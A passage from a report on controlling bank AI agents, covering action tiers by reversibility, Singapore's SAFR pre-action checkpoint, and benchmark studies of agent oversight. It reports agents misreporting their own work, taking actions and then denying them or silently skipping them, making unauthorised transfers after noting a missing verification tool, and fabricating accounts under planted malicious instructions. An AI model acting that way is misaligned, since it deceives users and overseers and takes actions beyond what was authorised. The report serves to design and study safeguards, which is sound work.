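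Some classes also cover actions with very different consequences. A currency report and a SAR are both A10, although mistakes in a currency report are much easier to correct. A payment reminder and a letter that demands full repayment of a mortgage are both A7. A sanctions block looks much like a hold, but the bank cannot lift it without the government's permission.

The draft gives reading no reversibility grade, and a footnote excludes data leakage and theft through cyber vulnerabilities. It records the sensitivity of the data an agent can reach as a separate risk, which can make a read-only agent materially riskier. The risk is greater if the agent can also send email. The draft covers such combinations in systems of several agents, where the bank must record any action that the agents can perform together but not alone. A bank should also record what a single agent can do by combining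 data access with email.

### A checkpoint before each action

A ranking takes effect only when software applies it to a live tool call. On 3 July 2026, Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), published a design for this called *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). Eight companies helped develop it, including HSBC, JPMorganChase, OCBC and Visa, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*.

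SAFR puts a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. The agent first submits a structured record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents in Finance* describes the four components that handle this record. For an agent that proposes to report a default, they might work like this:

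1. The identity check confirms that the proposal comes from an agent in the bank's register.
2. The rulebook supplies the rules that apply, which may come from the bank's policies, regulations, product terms or a user's instructions. One might forbid reporting a default while a dispute is open.
3. The decision engine compares the proposal with those rules and chooses one of four outcomes.
4. The log records the decision in a form that nobody can alter without leaving a trace.

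The four outcomes are to deny the action, escalate it to a person, execute it automatically, or observe it, which means allowing it but flagging it for monitoring. Observing suits a short hold, because a reviewer can lift the hold an hour later, but it does little once a letter has left the bank.

The engine chooses among the outcomes based on reversibility, financial materiality, the severity of the effect on the customer, regulatory sensitivity, and how new or unusual the action is. Boksic (2026) lists these factors in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*, published on the website of a company that sells software for monitoring such systems. Only one of the five factors is money, which is a clear improvement on a value-based approval matrix. A bank still has to set its own thresholds and decide how much each factor counts.

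Banks can install the checkpoint by having the agent produce the record itself before each action or by having a gateway intercept the agent's outgoing calls, according to Fintech News Singapore. A gateway would detect the agent changing a status code but might miss the monthly file that a different program sends to the credit bureaus, so the bank has to attach its rule on default reports to the code change.

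The record can also be false. Boksic notes SAFR's warning that malicious instructions can lead an agent to fabricate a consistent account of what it did. A bank should therefore not rely on the agent's account alone to decide whether an action is reversible.

Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026) reported that industry participants have tested SAFR in payments and treasury work, wealth management, compliance reviews and client engagement. In the wealth management and client engagement cases that Rajah & Tann Asia summarise, the agents review documents and draft material. SAFR is also meant for agents that file regulatory reports, but these examples give little idea of how it would treat a filed report or a frozen account.

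SAFR is not regulatory guidance. It neither sets nor anticipates supervisory expectations, as the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) points out. *Singapore's Rulebook for Agentic Finance*, an essay by the consultant Singh, mistakenly treats SAFR's checkpoints as supervisory expectations that an examiner will test. A bank in Singapore can adopt a different design without breaching SAFR.

### What supervisors have said

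Singapore is preparing separate AI guidelines that will carry more weight. According to Ang and Samynathan (2026), in *Fintech 2026*, MAS issued a draft covering AI agents on 13 November 2025, and the consultation closed on 31 January 2026. In a parliamentary reply on 5 August 2026, MAS confirmed that the guidelines cover agents and said it was still finalising them. It plans to set out principles rather than fixed technical rules, so the final text is unlikely to contain a ranked list of actions. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026) describes a voluntary toolkit that banks can also use, which a consortium of financial institutions and other firms produced with MAS.

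Irreversible actions are addressed more directly by another Singaporean agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which oversees the digital economy. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, is voluntary and applies to every industry. It recommends that organisations decide in advance which actions need a person's approval, including irreversible ones such as permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. This would cover a letter calling in a mortgage, even though the letter has no amount attached. Read literally, it would also cover a thank-you email to a customer, so a bank needs some measure of severity too.

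SR 26-2, the main US guidance on banks' models, excludes generative and agentic AI. The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued it in April 2026 to cover model risk management, meaning how banks test and monitor the models they rely on. For generative and agentic AI, it directs banks to their broader risk management practices. A conventional credit-scoring model therefore falls under the guidance, but an agent that reads the score and writes to the applicant does not. Hsu and colleagues think this gives banks more flexibility but leaves a gap in supervisors' expectations. The laws on credit reporting, privacy and SARs still apply to the bank whatever software it uses.

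A bank could still apply SR 26-2's method to its agents. According to the software company MathWorks, the guidance bases a model's materiality on its purpose and its exposure, meaning how significant its output is to business decisions. If a bank measured an agent's exposure in dollars, reports of default would again score close to zero, and only the qualitative judgement about purpose could correct this.

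Other supervisors have mostly spoken about governance in general:

- In the UK, the head of the Financial Conduct Authority said in June 2026 that legislation "will never keep up" with AI and that the regulator would rely more on judgement.
- The EU's supervisory authorities have called for "enhanced governance" of the most advanced models in finance.
- Hong Kong relies on voluntary frameworks, according to the law firm Mayer Brown.
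- Malaysia's central bank told banks in July 2026 to put AI on the board's agenda.
- Indonesia's regulator has required boards to approve high-impact models since April 2025.
- The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, called on firms in June 2026 to create safeguards against AI risks, according to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026).

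PYMNTS and Singh report most of these positions, and none of them, as reported, ranks individual actions.

### What banks have disclosed about their own tiers

None of the banks discussed here appears to have published a list of which actions its agents may take alone, which need approval and which it bars.

DBS has described its controls more fully than most. Singh reports that a committee clears AI systems before the bank deploys them, and that software automatically withdraws a model if its performance crosses a set threshold. These controls apply to a whole system and do not specify whether an agent allowed to block a card is also allowed to close an account. Automatic withdrawal also does not undo actions the agent has already taken.

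According to Hsu and colleagues, BNY has a release-approval process for agents that employees build on Eliza, and JPMorgan, Citi and Wells Fargo run comparable platforms. JPMorgan, HSBC and OCBC helped develop SAFR, but this does not mean that any of them uses it to decide what its own agents may do. In October, Mannix (2026) reported in *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* that Barclays has a research system that monitors agents and flags those about to do something risky. A bank must decide what counts as risky before it can use such a monitor, but the monitor is not itself a set of tiers.

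Software companies are a little more specific. Akka's *Agentic AI for regulated finance*, a sales page, sorts responses to fraud into two tiers, with reversible actions executed automatically and irreversible ones escalated. Fiserv, which supplies banks with their core software, worked with six banks to build a platform that includes human approval and switches for stopping agents, but PYMNTS does not describe any ranking of actions in it.

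Banks have some reason to keep the details private, since a thief could use them to learn which activity triggers only a short hold. But they could publish the types of action that always need a person without revealing how they detect fraud. Customers would then know, for example, whether software alone can report them to a credit bureau.

### Combining several scores

A bank that considers more than money has to combine several scores into one tier. Suppose it scores each type of action from 1 to 4 on four factors. The scales here are invented, but the amounts come from the earlier sample matrix.

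| Score | Amount | Reversibility: what remains after correction | Customer effect while the mistake lasts | Records in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to $1,000 | Nothing that matters | Inconvenience | Under 10 |
| 2 | Up to $25,000 | Something the bank can make good, such as a late fee | Days without money or a service | 10 to 99 |
| 3 | Up to $500,000 | A lasting loss, such as a costlier mortgage | Weeks without money, credit or an account | 100 to 999 |
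| 4 | Over $500,000 | Severe harm, or a legal effect the bank cannot end alone | Danger, loss of a home or suspicion of a crime | 1,000 or more |

The reversibility score measures residual harm, as R did in the earlier formula. If it measured only whether the bank could recall a message, every thank-you email would score 4. The bank should score customer effect by the worst reasonably likely outcome, because an agent could send a customer's address to a violent former partner without information about their relationship.

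The combined score gives the action tier:

- **Tier 1:** the agent acts alone, and staff sample its work afterwards.
- **Tier 2:** the agent acts at once, and a person reviews each action within a day.
- **Tier 3:** a trained person approves the action before the commit point.
- **Tier 4:** the agent may only prepare the action, and a specialist decides.

Many risk scorecards use a weighted average. A bank used to judging risk by amount might give the amount 40% of the weight and each of the other three factors 20%, then round the result to the nearest tier. Alternatively, the bank could use the highest of the four scores.

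| Action | Amount | Reversibility | Customer effect | Batch | Weighted average | Tier by average | Tier by highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a street name | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Transfer $5 million within the bank | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 | 2 | 4 |
| Report one default | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1.8 | 2 | 3 |
| Report 10,000 defaults | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2.4 | 2 | 4 |
| Send a customer's address to an outsider | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2.2 | 2 | 4 |

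The weighted average puts everything except the street name in tier 2. The agent could therefore send the address at once, and a person would review it the next day, after the outsider already had it. The address scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.2. The amount scores only 1 but carries 40% of the weight, so it pulls the average down even though two other factors have the worst possible score of 4.

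Changing the weights helps less than one might expect. If w is the weight on the amount, an action that moves no money can average at most

w × 1 + (1 − w) × 4 = 4 − 3w

even if it scores 4 on everything else. It needs at least 3.5 to round up to tier 4, so w can be no more than one sixth. With four equal weights, w is a quarter and the maximum is 3.25, which means that no non-monetary action could ever reach tier 4.

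Removing the amount does not solve the problem either. With equal weights on the other three factors, sending the address averages 3.0 and reporting one default averages 2.3, because the batch size of one now pulls down the average. Each low-scoring factor a bank adds makes this worse. A monthly credit bureau file is routine, so a novelty score would lower its average further.

Some scorecards multiply scores instead. If the amount scale starts at 0, every action without an amount scores 0 overall, however much harm it does.

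Taking the highest score means that a low score on one factor can never cancel a high score on another. Hsu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the evidence behind an agent. They grade the evidence separately for the agent's autonomy, setting, actions and controls, and use the weakest grade as the overall grade. Their argument also applies well to approvals, although they do not propose a formula for them.

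The highest-score rule also has faults. It treats an action with one score of 4 the same as an action with four of them, and a single careless score can decide the tier. Adding factors also tends to move actions into higher tiers. Suppose 10% of action types score 4 on each factor, independently of the other factors. With four factors, 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, of action types are in tier 4, and with eight factors 57% are. In practice, the same actions often score 4 on several factors, so the shares would be smaller, but a bank that uses this rule should still keep the list of factors short and reserve the score of 4 for serious cases.

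### Ranking the five kinds of action

The table below applies the highest-score rule to the five kinds of non-monetary action, one record at a time. The amount and the batch size score 1 in every row. The scores are illustrative, and a bank with different customers or under different laws could reasonably change some of them.

| Action | Reversibility | Customer effect | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Credit bureau reporting** | | | |
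| Delete a disputed item | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Confirm a disputed item | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Report a default | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Freezing and closing accounts** | | | |
| Hold one payment for a day | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Extend a freeze on a whole account | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Close an account | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| File a marker with a fraud database | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Impose a sanctions block | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| **Disclosing data** | | | |
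| Send a customer a link behind a login | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Confirm a tenant's income on a fixed form, with consent | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Send files or free text about a customer to an outsider | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Binding notices** | | | |
| Waive a $40 fee | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Send the reasons for a credit refusal that a person has approved | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Refuse documents under a letter of credit | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Call in a whole mortgage | 4 | 4 | 4 |
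| **Regulatory reports** | | | |
| File a currency transaction report | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| File a SAR | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ask the UK authorities for consent to a payment | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Every kind of action spans more than one tier. Binding notices, for example, range from tier 1 to tier 4, so a bank that gave its agent a single "send notice" tool would have to either block fee waivers or let the agent call in mortgages. The bank should instead build separate tools for different notices and assign a tier to each tool.

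Putting all suspicious activity reports (SARs) in tier 4 is stricter than US law, since the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency has let a bank automate some reports about structuring. A bank with similar safeguards could put those reports in a lower tier and keep the rest in tier 4.

A tier determines who decides but not how long they have, so the bank should record any deadline next to the tier. For example, a bank has five banking days to refuse documents under a letter of credit.

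Read literally, the batch-size rule would put 10,000 corrected street names in tier 4 along with 10,000 default reports. If the bank has kept the old names, it can restore them all with one command. The rule would be more sensible if it counted only the records that the bank could not restore by itself.

### The cost of ranking too much as high risk

A bank that puts every non-monetary action in tier 3 or 4 out of caution could make the dangerous ones less safe. In an invented example, two reviewers have a combined 800 minutes a day. Each day the agents prepare 100 actions that could do serious harm, two of them wrong, and 700 that are almost harmless.

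| | Review the 100 serious actions | Review all 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Time per action | 8 minutes | 1 minute |
| Share of errors caught | 90% | 20% |
| Serious errors missed per day | 0.2 | 1.6 |

Reviewers who check every action miss eight times as many serious errors because they don't have time to read the files. To give all 800 actions eight minutes each, the bank would need 14 more reviewers. The catch rates are guesses, and a bank should test its own reviewers, but they are bound to give each action less attention as the queue grows. SAFR, as quoted by Akka, calls traditional oversight of every action "operationally impossible" at the speed and volume of agents. Akka sells an automated alternative, but the arithmetic supports the claim.

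Placing an action in too high a tier can also cause harmful delays, for example if one-day fraud holds had to wait for tier 3 approval. Barring an agent from a task usually returns the task to staff, who also make mistakes. Before moving an action to a higher tier, a bank should compare the agent's error rate with that of the people who would do the work.

Hsu and colleagues warn that institutions and vendors have an incentive to classify their agents favourably. A team that wants to deploy its agent soon may well find reasons to call an action reversible. People whose project depends on a low tier should therefore not assign the tiers.

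A bank can often avoid choosing between a slow queue and a risky action by changing the action. For example, an agent that writes free text to landlords belongs in tier 4, but it would move to tier 3 if it only entered a single income figure in a form. Tier 2 might be enough if ordinary software took the figure and the landlord's address from records that staff had already checked.

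## How software judges whether an action can be undone

Action tiers protect customers only if software assigns each tool call to the right tier. Suppose an agent calls a tool named "update account status" and enters code 97, for a charge-off. The status is an editable field on a clerk's screen, and anyone with permission can change it back in seconds, but only until another program sends the next monthly file to the credit bureaus.

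Software can judge whether an action can be undone by looking up a label that someone gave in advance to the tool that performs it, asking a language model, or searching a set of rules for another action that would reverse or offset it.

### Labelling tools in advance

A lookup table is the simplest method. *Can You Undo It?* provides one for 536 tools, including tools for editing files, querying databases and taking payments. It has five classes:

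- **R0:** the tool changes nothing.
- **R1:** the agent can restore the earlier state exactly.
- **R2:** a further action can offset the effect at a known and limited cost.
- **R3:** recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort.
- **R4:** nobody can undo or offset the effect.

A tool missing from the table gets the label R4. The label can also depend on what the agent enters, so a bank could treat code 97 more strictly than the code for a current account.

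A lookup is fast and gives the same answer every time, but if the label is wrong, so is the answer. Shaad Sufi, a co-author, rated 148 of the tools again, mostly by approving an AI model's suggestions, and agreed with the table on only 75. In 67 of the other 73 cases, the new rating was stricter. Some of the disagreement was over whether outsiders might see a change and who could reverse it, which are also difficult questions for code 97. Many tools come with hints from their makers, such as "read-only" or "destructive". A bank that relied on those hints would get a different class from the table's for 118 of the 481 tools that had comparable hints.

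Labels can depend on what the agent has already done. *Can You Undo It?* applied several rules to recorded runs, some of which contained planted malicious instructions. One rule treated any outgoing call as irreversible once the agent had read data. It caught all 29 traceable harmful actions, compared with 18 for a rule that only distinguished reading from writing, and increased approvals in harmless runs from 1,895 to 1,904. The whole improvement came from counting web page visits as possible leaks.

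Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use a similar scheme to describe a whole task. They sort tools into idempotent (which in their usage means that the tool leaves the outside world unchanged), reversible, compensable and irreversible, and define the reversibility ratio as

ρ = (idempotent tools + reversible tools) ÷ all tools

Suppose an agent has six tools that read records, two that have an exact inverse, one that emails customers and one that changes account status. Its ratio, ρ, is 0.9 if the bank labels the status tool reversible and 0.8 if the bank labels it compensable. The ratio is only a rough guide because it ignores how often the agent uses each tool and how much harm the tool can do. Most of the actions taken by an agent with a ratio of 0.9 could still be account charge-offs. Zhai and colleagues infer that an agent taking n actions will take, on average, at least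 (1 − ρ) × n that it cannot undo freely, but this holds only if it uses its tools about equally often.

Labels help with repairs. In a test with simulated tools for planning events, arranging travel and publishing reports, a user changed the instructions partway through. One method kept the work done before the first conflicting action that had no exact inverse, and undid the rest. It scored about as well as undoing everything and starting again (3.07 against 3.17 out of 5), and discarded 0.78 finished steps per run instead of 11.41. A bank that discovered a wrong charge-off could also keep the agent's earlier work on the account. But the tools in the test came with labels, so the test didn't measure how well anyone would label a bank's tools.

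*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system for running agents. The system gives each tool the weakest undo guarantee among its effects. If a tool edits a file and also runs an irreversible command, the whole tool counts as irreversible. Developers may declare a tool less reversible than its effects imply, but the system will not start if they declare it more reversible. One of the system's grades, "agent-reversible", suits bank records well. It covers effects where the system can restore the agent's own state, although the change may already have been visible to the outside world.

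L3M's rule gives the right answer for the account status only if the list of effects is complete. L3M builds that list from what the tool's own code can reach. The status tool's code only writes to a database, so a bank using this approach would have to add the reporting effect by hand.

L3M also has an exception that a bank should not copy here. If a person has limited in advance where an effect can go, such as which websites the agent may contact, the tool runs without review even though nobody can undo the effect. Limiting an agent to the three credit bureaus would satisfy the exception, but reporting a false default to those bureaus is what causes the harm.

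### Asking a language model

A language model can read the tool's description, the customer's file and the bank's procedures, so it might notice a link to the bureau file even if nobody put that link in a table. But it can miss the link if none of those documents mentions it. None of the research described here measures how often a model correctly judges whether an action can be undone. There is better evidence on a related ability, stopping when an action would be a mistake.

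*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated software environments. The tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, and the agent should carry out one but refuse or ask a question in the other. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest with 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.4%, and the average was 45.7%. Banks can now use newer models, which may do better.

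In 31 of the pairs, the user asks for a high-stakes, irreversible action, such as posting their salary in a company chat channel, and shows no sign of having considered the consequences. Scores on these pairs ranged from 6.7% to 53.3% and averaged about 36%. Some models were much better at stopping than these scores suggest. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped when it should have in 77.5% of the pairs where it completed the ordinary task. The same figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro was 10%.

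The agents were no more careful when a task involved changing something. They correctly held back on 58.5% of those tasks, compared with 61.8% of the tasks that only asked for information. A bank therefore can't assume an agent will hesitate before an action that is hard to undo.

In tasks where agents should have stopped, they did so properly in 59.9% of runs and went ahead in 19.7%. In another 17.8%, they did not take the critical action but never told the user, who might assume they had. In the remaining 2.6%, they took the action and then claimed they had not.

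Some of the failures were serious. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorised $500 transfers after acknowledging that the tool for verifying them was missing. Three models tried to send $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't have the money. The tasks included simulated transfers but did not test agents doing a bank's own work on customer records.

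A language model is probably more useful as a second check than as the only one. L3M first grades a tool by its effects. By default, it sends a call to a reviewer model only if nobody can undo the call and no limit set in advance covers it. Eisenach and colleagues warn that the agent's stated reason may omit where a value came from. An agent might justify a charge-off by writing that the loan is 180 days overdue, without mentioning that the count depends on a cheque nobody could match to an account.

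### Searching for a way back

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes software that looks for a specific way to undo or offset a proposed action, and blocks the action if it finds none that is good enough. A person first writes down how the tools relate to each other. Each relation gives a score, φ, between 0 and 1. In the table, w is that person's confidence in the relation and l is the loss that remains after compensation.

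| Relation | Meaning | Score φ |
|---|---|---|
| T1, inverse | Another tool exactly reverses the action | w |
| T2, bounded reversibility | The action is reversible while a stated condition holds | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| T3, compensation | Another tool offsets the action at some cost | w × (1 − l) |
| T4, consumption | The action uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| T5, outside effect | The action has an effect outside the system, such as an email | 0 |

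When an agent proposes a change, the software works through five steps:

1. It rebuilds the current state from the database and the agent's completed tool calls.
2. It takes the proposed calls, latest first, and lists the relations that offer a way back from each. It ignores any relation drafted by a language model until a person has approved it.
3. It combines these into possible recovery sequences and checks for steps that conflict over the same field.
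4. It gives each sequence the score of its weakest step and rejects any sequence below 0.80. This is the hard gate.
5. From the sequences that pass, it chooses the one with the smallest cumulative loss, which is the sum of (1 − φ) × l over all steps. If none passes, it blocks the call and reports the step responsible.

The software doesn't use a language model to make the decision. It also never carries out or simulates the recovery, so a high score means that someone has written down a plausible way to undo the action, not that the method works.

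Suppose an agent wants to charge a $40 late fee, and the bank has two ways to refund it, both with w = 0.95. Crediting the account has a loss of 0.10, so it scores 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. Mailing a cheque has a loss of 0.15 and scores 0.8075. Both pass the gate. Their cumulative losses are 0.145 × 0.10 = 0.0145 and 0.1925 × 0.15 = 0.029, so the software chooses the credit. The software uses cumulative loss only to rank recovery plans that have passed the gate, and sets no limit on it. Ten such fees proposed together would still score 0.855, because the gate uses only the weakest step's score, however many steps there are. A bank worried about large batches would have to add a cap on the total.

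Kang and colleagues tested the software on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company, but not a bank. Six mostly small models made 150 attempts at each kind of task under each of four arrangements: no check, a critic based on the language model GPT-4o-mini, a list of compensating actions, and POLAR. The critic and the list are adapted from earlier systems. The table shows the six models' average scores, where 1 would mean completing every task.

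| Tasks | No check | Language-model critic | List of compensating actions | POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Retail | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Telecom | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

POLAR improved the score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and task. Weaker models gained most on the airline tasks, where Qwen3-8B rose from 0.35 to 0.46. Qwen3.5-27B, the strongest model on those tasks, fell from 0.66 to 0.54. GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.46 to 0.21 in retail, where POLAR most often blocked returns and exchanges. It treated these as outside effects, although customers may well have wanted them. A bank could have the same problem if its software refused to send customers statements they had asked for.

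The airline gains may come from blocking changes rather than from searching for a way to undo them. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-8B, Kang and colleagues allowed only T1 relations. The airline rules contain none, so the software blocked nearly every change, yet the score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 under the usual relations. The scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, and nobody established which of the 1,745 blocked calls would have been harmful. There is no good evidence yet that the search does better than refusing most changes, but it does provide a specific reason for each refusal, which bank staff could check and correct.

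### When the charged-off status stops being reversible

In an invented example, an agent wrongly charges off a loan on 2 November, and the bank sends its monthly file to the credit bureaus on the 30th. The bank could write a T2 relation for its status tool, with w = 0.99 and the condition that the charge-off code has not yet gone to the bureaus.

| Date | What happens | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
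| Monday 2 November, morning | The agent enters code 97 | Staff restore the old code |
| Monday 2 November, night | The collections system copies the code | Staff correct both systems, if they know about the copy |
| Monday 30 November | The bank sends the monthly file | The bureaus must apply a correction |
| Thursday 3 December | A lender refuses the customer a loan because of the entry | The customer has to ask the lender to reconsider |

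The software checks the call on 2 November, when the condition holds, so the call scores 0.99 and passes. That score is out of date four weeks later, but nothing triggers another check. The same call made on 30 November, five minutes before the file is sent, would also score 0.99.

In practice, the bank can only reverse the change if somebody notices the mistake in time. If errors go unnoticed for m days on average, with the same chance of discovery each day, the chance of finding one within t days is

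1 − e^(−t/m)

If errors take an average of 10 days to find (m = 10), the bank has a 94% chance of catching the error before the file goes out when the agent makes the change 28 days ahead. If the agent makes the change only one day ahead, the chance is about 10%. If the bank relies on customer complaints and m is 60, the chance is only 37% even with 28 days. A more useful label would therefore be "reversible until 30 November", with an estimate of how long such errors usually take to find.

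A language model would need the same information about the file and the date. The tests by Liu and colleagues can't show how well models handle this, because only the agent's own calls change the simulated environments during a task. In a bank, other programs and people also make changes while the agent works, often in systems it has no permission to read.

### Why restoring a database is not enough

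A rollback cancels a group of database changes, but it only works before the database makes them final. In tests for *Can You Undo It?*, the database tool made each update final before returning its result to the agent, so a later rollback command had no effect. Somebody then has to restore the old value from a saved copy.

*Can You Undo It?* sets three conditions for exact restoration. A complete record of the earlier state must exist, the person or agent must be able to restore it without help, and no outsider must have seen or acted on the change. The status change may meet all three on 2 November, but it fails the third once the bureaus have the file, however good the bank's backups are.

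Agents can also destroy the record needed to restore an earlier state. *Bank-World* is the only one of these tests set in a bank, which was simulated, and its tasks did not include judging reversibility. In its equipment financing task, the four models replaced an existing review note in 31 of 32 attempts and lost its statement that the supporting materials were already attached. Hsu and colleagues, who sort actions into twelve classes, count writing case notes as reversible, but that is true only if the system keeps old versions.

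Restoring an old copy can erase other people's work. In the file tests for *Can You Undo It?*, restoring the saved version erased a later edit by someone else in all eight cases. If a clerk records a $300 payment on 9 November and a colleague then restores the whole account record from 2 November, the payment disappears. It is safer to change back only the status, and only if it still contains the code the agent entered. A similar conditional update in the database tests preserved later changes.

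If staff restore the old status on 1 December, the bank's record is right again, but the bureaus still have the charge-off and the bank still has a legal duty to correct their records promptly. This might make the error harder to find, because anyone who opens the account sees a normal status and has no reason to contact the bureaus. The bank should keep the wrong entry in the account's history, with the dates it was in force, so that staff can trace which files and letters included it.

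For a call like this one, a bank would do best to start from a fixed label based on the furthest effect that staff have traced, and let rules or a language model move the call only to a stricter tier. If the model wrongly tightens the tier, a person spends a few minutes on an unnecessary review, whereas wrongly loosening it might send a false charge-off to three credit bureaus. A language model could also help staff prepare the labels by searching system documentation for every program that reads the status field, as long as a person confirms what it finds.

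## Waiting periods and human review before an action takes effect

Knowing that a charge-off can be reversed until 30 November helps only if someone or something checks it before then. A bank can delay an action, start with a smaller or temporary version, or require a person's approval. Most banks rely on approval by a person, although recent experiments suggest that people reviewing an AI agent's work miss many of its mistakes.

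### Ways to slow an action down

| Safeguard | Suits | Fails for |
|---|---|---|
| Separate permissions to draft and to send | Letters calling in a mortgage, SARs, files for outsiders | Card blocks during live fraud; notices with a deadline, unless someone watches the queue |
| Queue with a cancellation window | Default reports, account closures | Live fraud; document refusals close to the deadline |
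| Temporary measure first | Freezes, closures, doubtful credit entries | SARs, which have no provisional form |
| Small first batch | Notices to many customers | Single actions; errors that surface months later |
| Cap on customers per run | Any action that one fault could repeat | Breach notices, which must reach everyone in time |

The bank separates drafting from sending by giving the agent a login that can only add drafts to a queue, and giving a different program the only login that can send. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, recommend tying each approval to the exact action and repeating the check if anything changes afterwards. Otherwise, a reviewer might approve a letter warning that the bank will call in a mortgage, and the agent could then change it to say that the bank has already done so.

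A queue with a cancellation window releases each action at a set time unless someone cancels it. Sending the customer a warning letter makes it more likely that a mistaken action will be cancelled. Suppose a bank is about to report 10,000 defaults, 100 of them false, and first writes to every borrower at $1 a letter. If 40 of the 100 borrowers wrongly listed as in default send proof in time, the bank spends $10,000 and prevents $288,000 of harm, using the earlier figure of $7,200 per false report. The bank can't send a warning letter before filing a suspicious activity report (SAR), because the letter would reveal the SAR.

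The bank also has to decide what happens if no reviewer responds. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026, revised in May), from Singapore's IMDA, suggests denying an action by default when human supervisors are unreachable. That works well for reporting a default, which can usually wait. But a bank that does not refuse documents presented under a letter of credit within five banking days has to pay. It should pass the draft refusal to a second specialist while there is still time. If that person is also unavailable, sending a complete refusal will probably cost less than staying silent, because the bank can usually still pay after a wrong refusal, perhaps with interest.

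Temporary measures are also useful outside fraud cases. A bank can leave a doubtful late payment out of this month's credit file and report it next month if it proves correct. Each temporary measure needs an expiry date and a rule for what happens then. A bank cannot choose a temporary measure once it has confirmed a sanctions match, because the law requires it to block the property.

Software engineers often release a change to a few users first, which they call a canary release. Hsu and colleagues include this in their catalogue of controls for agents. It suits messages that customers answer quickly. An agent could send 100 notices about new fees, wait two days for complaints and then send the rest. Complaints about false default reports may take months, so the first batch of those should go to a reviewer, not to the credit bureaus. If a fault affects a share f of the records, a random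 sample of n records misses it with probability

(1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose the fault affects only borrowers on payment holidays, who make up 5% of the file. A random sample of 20 records would miss it 36% of the time, and a random sample of 60 about 5% of the time. A small sample would be more likely to catch the fault if the bank included records from each kind of account.

A cap limits how many customers an agent may affect before a person authorises more. If a bank will tolerate $100,000 of harm from one undetected fault, and each false default report does $7,200 of harm, the cap should be 13 reports. The bank must count reports across all its agents and runs, since 50 runs of 13 reports each would affect 650 people.

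A cap can also make the bank break the law. If a data breach affects 10,000 customers and state law gives the bank 30 days to notify them, an agent limited to 50 notices a day would need 200 days. An attack on 1,000 accounts would require more fraud holds than any sensible cap allows, so a duty manager must be able to raise the cap within minutes.

### How well people catch an agent's mistakes

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people to watch for rare failures, a task they do badly. Hossain and colleagues tested a modern version of the problem with 80 volunteers, who each approved or rejected 12 proposed actions, half of them unsafe. In one example, a user had told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asked to send the auditor a file called report.csv, which contained the raw invoice rows.

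Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instruction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

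Giving reviewers more information clearly helped. The benefit of rearranging it is uncertain, since the data are consistent with anything from a 20-point fall in unsafe approvals to a 4-point rise. Even with the best display, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions. The reviewers were unpaid and were not reviewing their own employer's work, so a bank's staff might do better. But half of the proposals in the study were unsafe, and people may well be less alert when only one in a hundred is.

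The experiment closest to bank compliance work used real debt-collection lawsuits from Los Angeles. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, asked 66 law students to check whether lawsuits met requirements such as a documented balance and date of last payment. Some students also saw an AI system's recommendation on each requirement, with quotations from the case file. These students were more accurate by 5.3 percentage points and took 26% less time per requirement.

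The students caught most of the AI's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students would have avoided. They rejected 94% of the cases in which the plaintiff had requested more than the complaint allowed, compared with 61% without AI help. For cases with faulty address evidence, the share was 63% with AI help and 68% without it, a difference of one case. People may miss far more under normal conditions. In one sample, the court had granted all 92 requests, although the researchers found serious defects in six.

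#### Evidence helps more than explanations

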